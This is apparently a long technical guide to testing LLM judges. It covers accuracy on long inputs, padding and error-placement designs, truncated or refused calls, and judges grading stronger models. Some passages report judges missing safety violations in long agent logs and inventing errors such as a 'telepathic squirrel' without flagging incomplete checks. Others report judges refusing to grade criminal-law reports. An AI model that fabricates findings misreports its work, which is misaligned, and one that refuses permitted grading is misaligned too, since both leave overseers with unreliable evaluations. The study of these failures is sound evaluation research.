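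The judge has to assess the guide's organisation, check that its parts agree with each other and decide whether it answers the question. For the answer about the manual, the judge has to find the passage that supports or contradicts one sentence. In the agent's log, the meaning of a step depends on earlier steps, and a mistake may not show in the final reply. A judge can do well on one of these tasks and fail on another, so each needs its own test.

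There are also several reasons why a judge might fail.

| Cause of failure | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The software cuts off or refuses the input | Error messages, missing verdicts, or verdicts that don't change when someone deletes the end of the text | Count the tokens in the whole prompt and log every failed call |
| The judge misses the decisive passage | Wrong on the full text, right on the passage alone | Show the judge only that passage |
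| The judge has to combine many requirements | Right about each requirement, wrong overall | Ask about one requirement at a time |
| The judge mistakes richness for substance | High scores for long, well-organised text that doesn't answer the question | Add correct but irrelevant material and see whether the score rises |

The remedy for a judge's errors on long inputs depends on their cause. A larger context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in) prevents the input from being cut off, but it won't stop a judge from giving higher scores for irrelevant detail.

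### Sorting real items by length

The easier design uses items that already have labels.

1. Count the tokens in the whole prompt, including the rubric and any reference answer. Record the length of the answer, the source material and the agent's log separately.
2. Divide the items into length groups within each type of task. Otherwise the long group may consist mostly of, say, legal questions.
3. Keep the share of correct outputs and the mix of graded models similar across groups.
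4. Report sensitivity, specificity and the number of failed calls for each group.
5. Compare how often the human raters disagree in each group. If they disagree more on long items, those items are harder or their labels are noisier, and the judge would probably do worse on them at any length.

Each group contains different items, so a test for a fall from 85% to 75% needs about 247 items per group.

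Even with these controls, long items are often difficult for reasons other than length. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent logs with expert labels. Three judges accepted 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the logs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. The paper warns that these figures don't show that length caused the drop. The longest group includes runs that reached the step limit, and a successful run that never stopped on its own may be hard to recognise as a success even if its log is short.

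### Padding an item or moving an error through it

The alternative is a matched design, in which the same item appears at several lengths.

1. Choose short items with reliable labels. Include those that the judge gets wrong, because a set of only correct verdicts contains some lucky ones and accuracy would fall on a second run anyway.
2. Make a copy of each item with one planted error that is serious enough to change the correct verdict.
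3. Pad both copies to, say, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens with material on the same topic that has no bearing on the verdict.
4. In the damaged copy, place the error near the beginning, in the middle and near the end.
5. Have a person check a sample, since padding can accidentally contradict the answer or give away the error.
6. For each length and position, subtract the share of clean copies that the judge flags from the share of damaged copies that it flags.

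With two padded lengths, each item has ten versions, two short and eight padded. Testing 139 items therefore takes 1,390 judge calls but far fewer human labels.

Mohammadi calls the subtraction in step 6 paired discrimination. Suppose a judge flags 90% of damaged and 5% of clean items when they are short, and 80% of damaged and 40% of clean items when they are long. The difference between the two rates shrinks from 85 points to 40, even though the detection rate falls by only 10. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, the judge that didn't see the steps detected 45% of the faults that left the outcome intact, but subtracting its flag rate on clean items left only about 5 points.

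In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use a good method of producing the padding to create training data. They find the passages the verdict depends on, have a strong model judge the answer with only those passages, and then put the discarded passages back until the text reaches the target length. The padding looks natural because it comes from the same document. A tester can use the same method with an expert in place of the strong model.

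The choice of padding affects a judge's scores. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, which used documents of up to 19 sentences, similarity scores out of 100 were up to 9.7 points higher when the text around the altered sentence came from an unrelated document. Scores rose in 19 of 21 combinations of model and type of change. This is likely because text on the same topic can contradict the altered sentence, which makes the change easier to notice. A test with random filler would partly measure the loss of these clues.

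The effect of position depends on the model and the task. When the change came in the first half of the document, GPT-4o gave scores up to 5.3 points lower and Gemma 4 up to 6.0 points lower, while the bias of the other five models was at most about one point in the original context. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) reports a different pattern in financial documents, where errors near the end were the easiest to find and errors in the middle the hardest. That could be a position effect, or the errors in the middle could be subtler. Testing the same error at different positions in one document would show which explanation is right.

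Scores in *Semantic Needles* also rose with the length of the document. This may be reasonable, because changing one sentence out of 19 leaves about 95% of the text intact. If one wrong dosage makes a whole medical report unacceptable, the rubric has to include that rule.

Padding isolates length better than sorting does, but it is less realistic. In a real report, the conclusion on page 12 may contradict a table on page 3, and padding around a single planted error doesn't reproduce that problem. Using both designs helps. If accuracy falls by 15 points between short and long real items but by only 3 when the same items are padded, something other than length probably explains most of the larger drop.

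### LongJudgeBench: judging long answers

The most direct evidence on long answers comes from Chen and colleagues' LongJudgeBench. Its 1,944 instances come from six datasets, and the outputs average about 9,250 tokens.

| Dataset | What the judge grades | Instances | Average tokens | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Chinese research reports | 200 | 18,013 | Scores from three experts |
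| RealDeepResearch | Chinese and English reports with tables, figures and layout | 640 | 10,131 | Scores from two annotators, plus a third if they differ widely |
| SurGE | Computer science surveys | 82 | 28,758 | Rankings by two experts |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Pairs of creative texts | 526 | 3,509 | Agreement of at least two of three evaluators |
| VerifyBench | Worked answers, right or wrong | 316 | 3,053 | At least two annotators |
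| MA | Pairs of medical reviews | 180 | 4,764 | Preferences of eight graduate students |

Some of the material isn't very long. Half of the VerifyBench answers have fewer than 1,700 tokens.

Chen and colleagues tested eight judge configurations: Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They ran each with four prompts: a plain one, one with a rubric, one with a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), and one with both. The best of the 32 combinations, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached an accuracy of 67.4%. The average was 56.4%, and only 12 combinations exceeded 60%. The OpenAI models were well behind the frontier in late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

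Except on VerifyBench, accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge orders the same way as the human raters. A tie counts as correct only if the human scores are also tied, so guessing doesn't necessarily give 50%. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 got 33% of pairs right when judging the content of surveys, but its rank correlation was close to zero (−0.05). It must have ordered about as many pairs correctly as incorrectly, so roughly a third were probably ties or failed calls.

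The next table averages the eight configurations, using the published scores.

| Task | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
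| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that references raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, but the two averages cover different datasets because creative writing has no suitable references. On the datasets that both settings share, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 58.7%. Most of that rise comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct final answer and the judge only has to compare answers. Without VerifyBench, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 54.1%.

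Rubrics show a similar pattern. They raised overall average accuracy from 53.3% to 55.7%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeepResearch Bench. Average accuracy across the other six rows of the table was 53.1% with a plain prompt and 53.2% with a rubric. For surveys, rubrics improved accuracy when judging structure but reduced it when judging content.

Failed calls make these comparisons harder to interpret. Some prompts exceeded the judge's context window, especially when they included both a reference and a rubric, and some judges refused to grade reports about criminal law. Chen and colleagues counted every failure as an error. If a share f of calls fails and the judge is right on a share a of the rest, the reported accuracy is

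(1 − f) × a

so a judge that is right on 70% of the items it reads scores 56% if one call in five fails. Failures therefore lower the scores of the settings with the longest prompts, even where the extra material would have helped.

Overlong prompts don't explain every drop in accuracy, however. When Qwen3-Max received a rubric as well as a reference, its accuracy on the structure of surveys fell from 82% to 50%, while its accuracy on their content rose from 73% to 76%. Both tasks use the same surveys, so overlong prompts should have lowered accuracy on both.

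Averaging pairwise accuracy over the two presentation orders hides another weakness, position bias. On creative writing with a plain prompt, GPT-4o mini scored 51.1% and Kimi-K2.6 scored 55.9%, but GPT-4o mini picked the same position in both orders on 78.7% of pairs, compared with 10.6% for Kimi. Each such pair adds one correct verdict out of two, so the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders is the average accuracy minus half the share of same-position pairs. This gives about 12% for GPT-4o mini and 51% for Kimi, assuming no ties or failed calls.

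### Length trends and misleading richness in LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues also sorted the items in each dataset by length into four groups and tested four of the stronger judges with a plain prompt. Accuracy generally fell as items got longer on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench. On DeepResearch Bench, it peaked in the second-shortest group. Some judges did better on longer creative texts, and accuracy on the medical reviews showed no clear trend.

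The trend on SurGE may have little to do with length. Each topic has four surveys: one by people, averaging 23,419 tokens, two by more elaborate automated systems, averaging 42,429 and 47,028, and one by a simple baseline system, averaging 2,156. Chen and colleagues measured the length of a pair as the average of its two texts, so the three pairings that include the baseline are the shortest, at about 13,000, 22,000 and 25,000 tokens. The other three run from about 33,000 to 45,000. If the baseline's surveys are usually the worst, as seems likely, the short pairs are also the easiest to rank. A tester could check this by comparing the judge's results on short and long pairs with similar gaps between their human scores.

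Qwen3-Max mistook richness for substance most clearly in grading two reports. The first answered a user who asked how to simulate an external electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens on software syntax and general background but dealt with the uncertain orientation in only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. The second report, at 14,000 tokens, confused a new communication method with a similar, older one. Qwen3-Max made the same mistake and gave the report 8.85, while the human score was 5.37.

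Neither case proves that length raised the score, because a judge that marked every report three points too high would produce the same gaps. A tester should therefore compare the gaps with the judge's usual difference from human scores. The padding test is more direct. If adding accurate background material that doesn't address the question raises the score, the judge is rewarding coverage.

### Grading short answers against long sources

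LongRewardBench, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *LongRM*, tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers after reading up to 128,000 tokens of context. They examined four judges more closely on two of its tasks, using 150 items in each of seven length groups. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the judges did well, and one was right almost every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four had fallen below 50% accuracy.

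Such low scores are partly due to missing verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% on one task at 128,000 tokens, although random guessing would score about 50%. Tang and colleagues found that judges often broke the required output format on long inputs, which would explain the gap. Testers should report invalid verdicts separately, since a stricter output format might fix them.

The judges in that trial were open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones do much better. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) uses pairs from LongRewardBench to compare generative judges with decision models, which return a probability without writing any text. Of the 243 pairs, 27 were too long for Kev-4B, a small decision model. The table shows accuracy on the other 216.

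| Judge | 4K tokens (59 pairs) | 8K (59) | 16K (48) | 32K (41) | 64K (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | 78.0% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 56.1% | 44.4% |
| Jev 1.14 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 77.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9% | 76.3% | 75.0% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 79.7% | 71.2% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6, no extended reasoning | 83.1% | 84.7% | 72.9% | 80.5% | 88.9% |

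Kev-4B's accuracy fell by almost 20 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. The length groups contain different pairs, but GPT-5.6 did slightly better on the 8,000-token pairs, so they weren't harder for every judge. With 59 pairs in each group, the 95% interval for Kev-4B's drop is about 2 to 35 points. GPT-5.6 averaged 81%, with a dip at 16,000 tokens but no steady decline.

Nine pairs are too few to measure accuracy at 64,000 tokens with any precision. Kev-4B was right on 4 of 9, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 19% to 73%. GPT-5.6 was right on 8 of 9, which is compatible with 57% to 98%.

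The labels add more uncertainty because Tang and colleagues ranked the answers with automatic measures, such as the overlap between a summary and a reference summary, instead of asking experts. A judge that prefers an accurate summary worded differently from the reference would score lower.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, study shorter sources but more demanding criteria. Their ContextualJudgeBench has 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, with sources averaging about 1,050 tokens and reaching about 11,400. The judge has to apply four criteria in a fixed order:

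1. If only one answer declines to respond, decide whether the source contains the information needed.
2. If both answers respond, prefer the one that the source supports better.
3. If the source supports both equally, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

The best judge, OpenAI's o1, reached a consistent accuracy of 55.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. It got 84.4% of question-answering pairs right when the two answers differed in faithfulness to the source, but only 15.3% when they differed in conciseness.

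Xu and colleagues conclude that long sources and long answers compound each other's effect on a judge's accuracy. Averaged over six strong judges, consistent accuracy on the longest answers fell from 58% with the shortest sources to 21% with the longest. On the shortest answers it rose from 57% to 64%, so a longer source alone did not lower accuracy.

The criteria may explain much of this pattern. In the question-answering pairs about conciseness, answers averaged 199 tokens, about twice the benchmark average, and sources averaged 1,086. The group with long answers and long sources therefore probably contains many pairs where the judge has to prefer the shorter answer, which these judges rarely do. Many pairs with long sources and short answers come from the easy task of rejecting an unnecessary refusal, on which o1 scored 96%. To measure the effect of length, a tester would have to compare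 short and long items within each criterion.

### Inputs that are cut off or refused

Software that runs a model may silently drop whatever exceeds a length limit. The judge then returns a normal-looking verdict based on only part of the input. If the answers come last in the prompt, the second one may be cut off.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges picked the code that developers had preferred, with about 500 comparisons in each of three settings. It then compared accuracy on prompts that fitted within the judge's input limit with accuracy on prompts that had to be shortened. For code completion, Skywork Critic 70B's accuracy was 49.4% on full prompts and 31.8% on shortened ones. The accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Atla Selene dropped from 47.3% to 18.2%.

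The full and shortened prompts are different items, and code that comes with a long file may be harder to judge even when nothing is cut. The difference in scores also varied greatly. Skywork Critic lost only one point on chat answers, while one small reward model scored 54.6% on full completion prompts and 100% on shortened ones, which suggests that very few prompts were shortened. To isolate the effect of shortening, a tester can take prompts that fit within the limit and cut them to a lower one, so that each item appears both whole and shortened.

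Mittal and colleagues used limits of 4,096 tokens for Skywork Critic and 2,048 for the smaller Atla Selene, but these may have been avoidable, since Xu and colleagues list a context window of 128,000 tokens for both. The lower limits may reflect how the researchers set up the software or how the developers trained the models. A tester should check the limit that the software applies, not just the one in the model's description. A simple test is to put a random code word in the last line of the input and ask the judge to repeat it. A correct reply shows that the end of the text reached the judge, though not that the judge used it in its verdict.

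Refused inputs are easier to notice but can still distort a ranking. The decision model d1-ultra has a context window of 32,000 tokens and failed on 92 of Subramanian's 243 pairs. Counting these as errors gives it an accuracy of 45.9%, well below Kev-4B's 55.6%. It scored 73.8% on the pairs it answered, but those were mostly the shorter ones. The fairest comparison uses pairs that both models could process. In the 4,000- and 8,000-token groups combined, d1-ultra was right on 71% and Kev-4B on 69%, a negligible difference.

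A tester should report the share of failed calls, the accuracy on completed calls and the accuracy on items that every judge completed. Accuracy that counts failed calls as errors is still useful to a company that has no other way to grade the items in those calls.

### Long records of an agent's actions

Judges also do worse on the longest logs when they assess each step. On the longest quarter of the logs in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy fell by 3.8 to 13.5 points for individual steps and by 10.8 to 21.7 points for finding the first error.

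Part of that second drop would occur even if the judge were equally accurate on every step. To place the first error at step 10, it has to be right about all ten steps. If it is right on each step 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it succeeds in 60% of cases. For an error at step 20, this falls to 36%. Before attributing the drop to length, a tester should calculate how far accuracy would fall for this reason alone.

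*Aligning Agents via Planning* found that judges often failed to penalise a safety violation at the end of a long log if the previous turns had been helpful and harmless. A company can test for this by planting the same violation after 5, 20 and 100 normal steps. It can also run the judge on logs of the same lengths without the violation, to check whether longer logs produce more false alarms.

*BabelJudge* (2026) applies the padding idea to agents by adding unnecessary steps to a correct log and measuring how often the judge prefers the longer version. It also makes edits that should lower the score, such as cutting a log off at the midpoint or giving a tool the wrong input. These edits expose a judge that isn't reading the steps.

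### Testing the remedies

Splitting a long input into parts can prevent the worst failures. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro had to find 180 planted errors in 60 documents. It found 50% when it received one document at a time, 60% in small batches and 2.8% in large batches. Its output for the large batches included invented errors, such as one involving a "telepathic squirrel" that appeared in none of the documents, and gave no warning that the check was incomplete. The paper recommends small batches and an automatic check that every reported error occurs in the source text.

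However, a judge that reads one chapter at a time can't notice that two chapters contradict each other. Splitting also makes false alarms accumulate. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of faultless parts, a faultless document split into 20 parts has a 33% chance of at least one flag. For computer-use logs with hundreds of steps, *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tried many judge designs and settled on one that reads the whole log in a single request.

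Another remedy is to retrieve only the relevant passages. Subramanian recommends this for small decision models but didn't test it on LongRewardBench. A tester can run the judge on the same items with the full text, with automatically retrieved passages and with passages selected by a person. Suppose accuracy is 70%, 78% and 90%, respectively. Retrieval is then worth using, but accuracy is still 12 points lower than with the hand-selected passages because the search misses or obscures evidence. If accuracy stays at 70% even with the hand-selected passages, the judge can't interpret the evidence and a better search won't help.

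*AgentHorizon* (2026) supports this separation. In its tests on long computer-use logs, judges had to both select the relevant evidence and work out what it implied for the user's request. Tools for searching the logs helped some judges and made no difference to others.

Retrieval is less suitable when the right verdict depends on something being absent. To confirm that a manual doesn't answer a customer's question, the judge has to read the whole manual or assume that the search missed nothing. Even with the full source, o1 was right on only 48.4% of the ContextualJudgeBench pairs in which the correct response was to decline to answer.

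Shortening the input has the same weakness. For 292 web-agent logs, Subramanian cut the agent's reasoning to 400 characters per step and the final page to 12,000 characters, and left out all screenshots. The judges could still tell success from failure fairly well, rating a successful run above a failed one 87% to 93% of the time. But they were poor at detecting unintended side effects, although this result is uncertain because there were only 19 cases. The missing text may have contained the evidence, or the judges may have missed evidence that remained. Running the full logs through a judge with a large enough context window would help to tell which.

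Asking about one criterion at a time can make a judge much more accurate. When Xu and colleagues told judges which criterion applied to each pair, o1's consistent accuracy on conciseness in question answering rose from 15.3% to 64.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 20.4% to 82.4%. On faithfulness in question answering, o1's accuracy barely changed (84.4% and 85.2%). The judges' trouble with conciseness therefore came largely from applying four criteria in order rather than from failing to recognise the shorter answer. In practice the gain would be at most this large, because a company doesn't know in advance which criterion will decide a comparison and would have to ask about all four separately, then combine the verdicts with a fixed rule.

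More computation is a less reliable remedy. Xu and colleagues found that majority votes among three judges, or among ten verdicts from the same judge, rarely helped. On LongJudgeBench, extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 57.6% to 52.5%. But in *AgentProcessBench*, Gemini's performance on long logs stayed fairly stable with reasoning and got much worse without it.

Whichever remedy a team chooses, it should also test the changed judge on short inputs. Tang and colleagues used two standard methods to extend the context window of a seven-billion-parameter judge from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Both methods somewhat improved its accuracy on long inputs but made it significantly worse on short ones.

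## Testing a judge on answers from a more capable model

A judge may be unable to determine whether an answer is right, and this is more likely when the graded model is more capable than the judge. Suppose the support company keeps its old judge but moves its chatbot to a newer model that can work out refunds across several orders, discounts and currencies. The judge might accept a wrong refund because the calculation looks careful, which lowers its specificity. Or it might make a mistake in its own calculation and reject a correct refund, which lowers its sensitivity.

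Testing a judge on a more capable model's answers is difficult because reference labels are scarcest where the graded model is best. For *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues had financial professionals write 160 business and finance questions with solutions, spending about an hour on each. Three people then graded each of 1,200 model responses to these questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Although the graders had a correct solution to refer to, all three agreed on only 54% of the responses. They reached no clear verdict on 14%, which the researchers dropped. If a model is better than the available experts, nobody can write the solutions.

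### Building a capability ladder

A tester can get around the shortage by using questions with known answers and hiding those answers from the judge. The judge then grades responses from models ranging from clearly weaker than itself to clearly stronger.

1. Collect tasks with a checkable answer, as close as possible to the real job. The support company could use past refunds, because its billing system holds the exact amounts. Private or new questions are best, since a judge that saw the answers in training would look better than it is.
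2. Have the judge answer every question itself. Its own accuracy marks its place on the ladder.
3. Choose about five graded models, for example two weaker than the judge, one about equal and two stronger, and give them all the same questions.
4. Compare each answer with the key, then ask the judge for a verdict without showing it the key.
5. Report sensitivity and specificity for each graded model. Split the results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly.
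6. Run the judge again with the key. If its specificity recovers, it lacked the knowledge to check the answers. If not, it has trouble comparing an answer with the key or following the rubric.

The strongest graded models need to supply the most answers, because they make few mistakes. Detecting a fall in specificity from 85% to 75% takes about 247 wrong answers per graded model. A model that is right half the time produces that many in about 494 answers, while one that is right 95% of the time needs about 4,940. Labeling the answers with the answer key is free, so the main expense is computing.

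If the judge's specificity falls as the graded models get stronger, the stronger models' mistakes may be more convincing, or they may simply occur on harder questions. The tester can check by comparing how the judge grades wrong answers from a weak and a strong model to the same questions. If the judge catches the weak model's mistakes but misses the strong model's, the latter are harder to spot. If the judge was fine-tuned on weaker models' outputs, part of the fall may also come from its unfamiliarity with answers like the strong model's.

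### Why accuracy can hide the fall

Consider a hypothetical judge that accepts 98% of correct answers from every model it grades, but rejects 80% of a weaker model's incorrect answers and only 40% of a stronger model's.

| | Weaker graded model | Stronger graded model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 50% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 98% | 98% |
| Specificity | 80% | 40% |
| Judge's accuracy | 89% | 92.2% |
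| Answers that the judge accepts | 59% | 94.2% |

The two accuracies are

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2%

The judge's accuracy rises by three points even though the share of errors it catches falls by half. The stronger model makes so few errors that missing most of them hardly affects overall accuracy.

The judge accepts fewer wrong answers, 6 in every 100 graded instead of 10, but it would have accepted only 2 if specificity had stayed at 80%. The lower specificity also makes improvement in the model harder to see. If the company improves the stronger model from 90% to 95% right, the share of answers the judge accepts rises only from 94.2% to 96.1%.

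Kappa falls from 0.78 to 0.47 in this example, but it can also fall just because errors become very rare. If specificity stayed at 80%, kappa would be 0.79 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 99% of the time.

Real judges can be even more lopsided. In the *Beyond Consensus* study, LLM judges assessed feedback on buggy Python programs. They accepted over 96% of correct feedback and caught under 25% of wrong feedback, according to *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary by AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore. If nine in ten outputs were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time.

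### When the graded system has better information

A graded system's tools or data can also give it an advantage over the judge. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested six systems, all running on Qwen3-14B, on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. One system had no sources, four retrieved passages from scientific papers, and one could also query the database of records.

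Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model than Qwen3-14B, judged the answers. Without the key, it accepted between 6% and 11% of the wrong answers from the systems that only retrieved passages, but 46.6% of the wrong answers from the database system, which was the most accurate of the six. As a result, it scored the database system at 66.4% when its true accuracy was 52.6%. The published figures imply that it also accepted about 84% of that system's correct answers, compared with 69% of correct answers overall. Opus seems to have been more likely to accept an answer if it came from the database system, whether the answer was right or wrong.

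With access to the retrieved passages, the database queries and their results, Opus accepted 26.0% of the database system's wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of its correct ones. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the score Opus gave the system, 52.2%, was close to its true accuracy. With the answer key, Opus accepted 0.8% of the wrong answers.

This resembles a drop in specificity at the top of a ladder, but with only one database system, a tester can't tell whether accuracy or the type of error caused it. A faulty filter in a database query is hard to notice in a summary of a few sentences, however capable the system that wrote it. A tester should record which sources and tools the graded system has. If the judge lacks them, the system belongs above the judge on the ladder, even if it runs on a weaker model.

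### Judges favour models that make similar mistakes

Two models with the same accuracy can be wrong on different questions. This affects the ladder because a judge is unlikely to notice a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models with chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

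κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The formula has the same structure as Cohen's kappa. To compute the observed agreement, c_obs, the tester multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option in a multiple-choice question, adds up the products, and averages these sums over all questions. If one model gives option A 80% and option B 20%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%, the question contributes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

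The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models would reach:

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × m

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and m is the average of 1 / (number of options − 1). If both models average 0.7 on four-option questions and c_obs is 0.75, then c_exp is 0.49 + 0.09 / 3 = 0.52, and CAPA is 0.23 / 0.48 ≈ 0.48. A value of zero means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean they make more of the same mistakes. Some simpler measures count any two wrong answers as agreement, but CAPA counts them only when both models lean towards the same wrong option.

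To test whether similarity affects verdicts, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without the answer options. They had 39 models answer each question twice, once as multiple choice and once as free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84.

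Part of this is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, lowest for Llama 3.3 70B and highest for Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 judges. With 39 models, a correlation of 0.35 has a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.60, so the bias of the least biased judges could be slight.

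A judge can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

These scores don't show whether the judges accepted more mistakes from similar models or rejected more correct answers from dissimilar ones. A ladder that reports sensitivity and specificity would separate the two. At each level, the tester could include two models of about equal accuracy, one with a high CAPA with the judge and one with a low CAPA. The two models would still differ in other ways. Goel and colleagues point out that their result is a correlation and that proving a cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

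Choosing a judge from another company may become a less effective precaution as models improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes, which fits the shared errors that Hossain and colleagues found among recent judges from different companies.

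### Questions that the judge cannot answer itself

Krumdick and colleagues tested five judges on questions that each judge had also answered itself, some correctly and some incorrectly. In the pairwise version, the judge had to pick the correct one of two responses. It received either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or a reference written by an expert. The table shows the judges' agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa.

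| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer | Questions it got wrong, expert's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

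Giving the judges the expert's answer restored most or all of the lost agreement, so their main problem was not knowing the answer. The questions that a judge gets wrong are probably also harder for anyone to grade.

A judge's verdicts are least reliable on the questions it gets wrong itself. This is a problem when grading a stronger model, which is stronger because it answers some of those questions correctly.

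A weaker judge with good reference answers can outperform a stronger one without them. When the judges graded one response at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert answers reached a kappa of 0.54 on questions it had answered correctly itself and 0.56 on those it had got wrong. GPT-4o without references reached 0.46 and 0.16. The two models got different questions right, so these figures cover different sets of questions, but the gap is large on the questions the judges got wrong, which matter most. A company with a limited budget may gain more from better reference answers than from a more expensive judge.

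The reference answers have to be correct, though. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 for maths and reasoning, they found a wrong result or invalid reasoning in 15. In a separate comparison, kappa averaged 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked did nearly as well as expert-written ones (0.61 and 0.69). Checking a model's answers may be enough, which would save a lot of expert time. But the comparison left out the questions that GPT-4o got wrong, for which it couldn't supply a correct answer to check.

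Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found the same problem in three languages. Without a reference answer, their judges tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding one changed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes mostly agreed with human annotations. This justifies the extra judge calls in step 6 of the ladder. Chalamalasetti and Vajjala likewise recommend trying a judge with references on a sample before using it without them.

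References are less useful when a task has many good answers. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 500 pairs from tasks with a single right answer was 0.919 with a reference answer and 0.645 with neither a reference nor other supplied knowledge. Part of this gain arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can just compare the two. On summaries, the judge flagged more correct sentences as errors when given a reference, although the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Someone grading advice or summaries should test whether a reference helps before adding one.

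A judge may also disregard the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that scores became unreliable when the reference contradicted what the judge had learned in training. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases in which a judge overruled a wrong reference and accepted a correct answer. Overruling the reference could cause errors on hard questions, where the judge is more likely to be wrong and the reference right. A tester can check for this by counting how often the judge still rejects answers that match the reference on questions it got wrong.

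### Does skill at a task predict skill at judging it?

Researchers disagree about whether the model with the best benchmark scores makes the best judge, as it should if judges struggle with questions they can't answer. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies on this. Tan and colleagues, who built JudgeBench, found a strong correlation between answering and judging, while Zeng and colleagues argued that the two skills don't necessarily go together.

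Lin and colleagues tested 11 judges on 21 tasks and found that models that answered more questions correctly were generally better judges. But whether a judge answered a particular question correctly was only weakly related to whether it graded an answer to that question correctly. The partial correlation between the two, controlling for whether the graded answer was correct, was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset and never above 0.5.

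The adjustment is necessary because most judges lean towards accepting answers. On MMLU-Pro, they marked 11 to 22 percentage points more answers as correct than were correct. When a question is easy enough for the judge to answer, the graded model has usually answered it correctly too, so a judge that accepts nearly everything will usually be right. Without the adjustment, that judge would appear to be good at grading.

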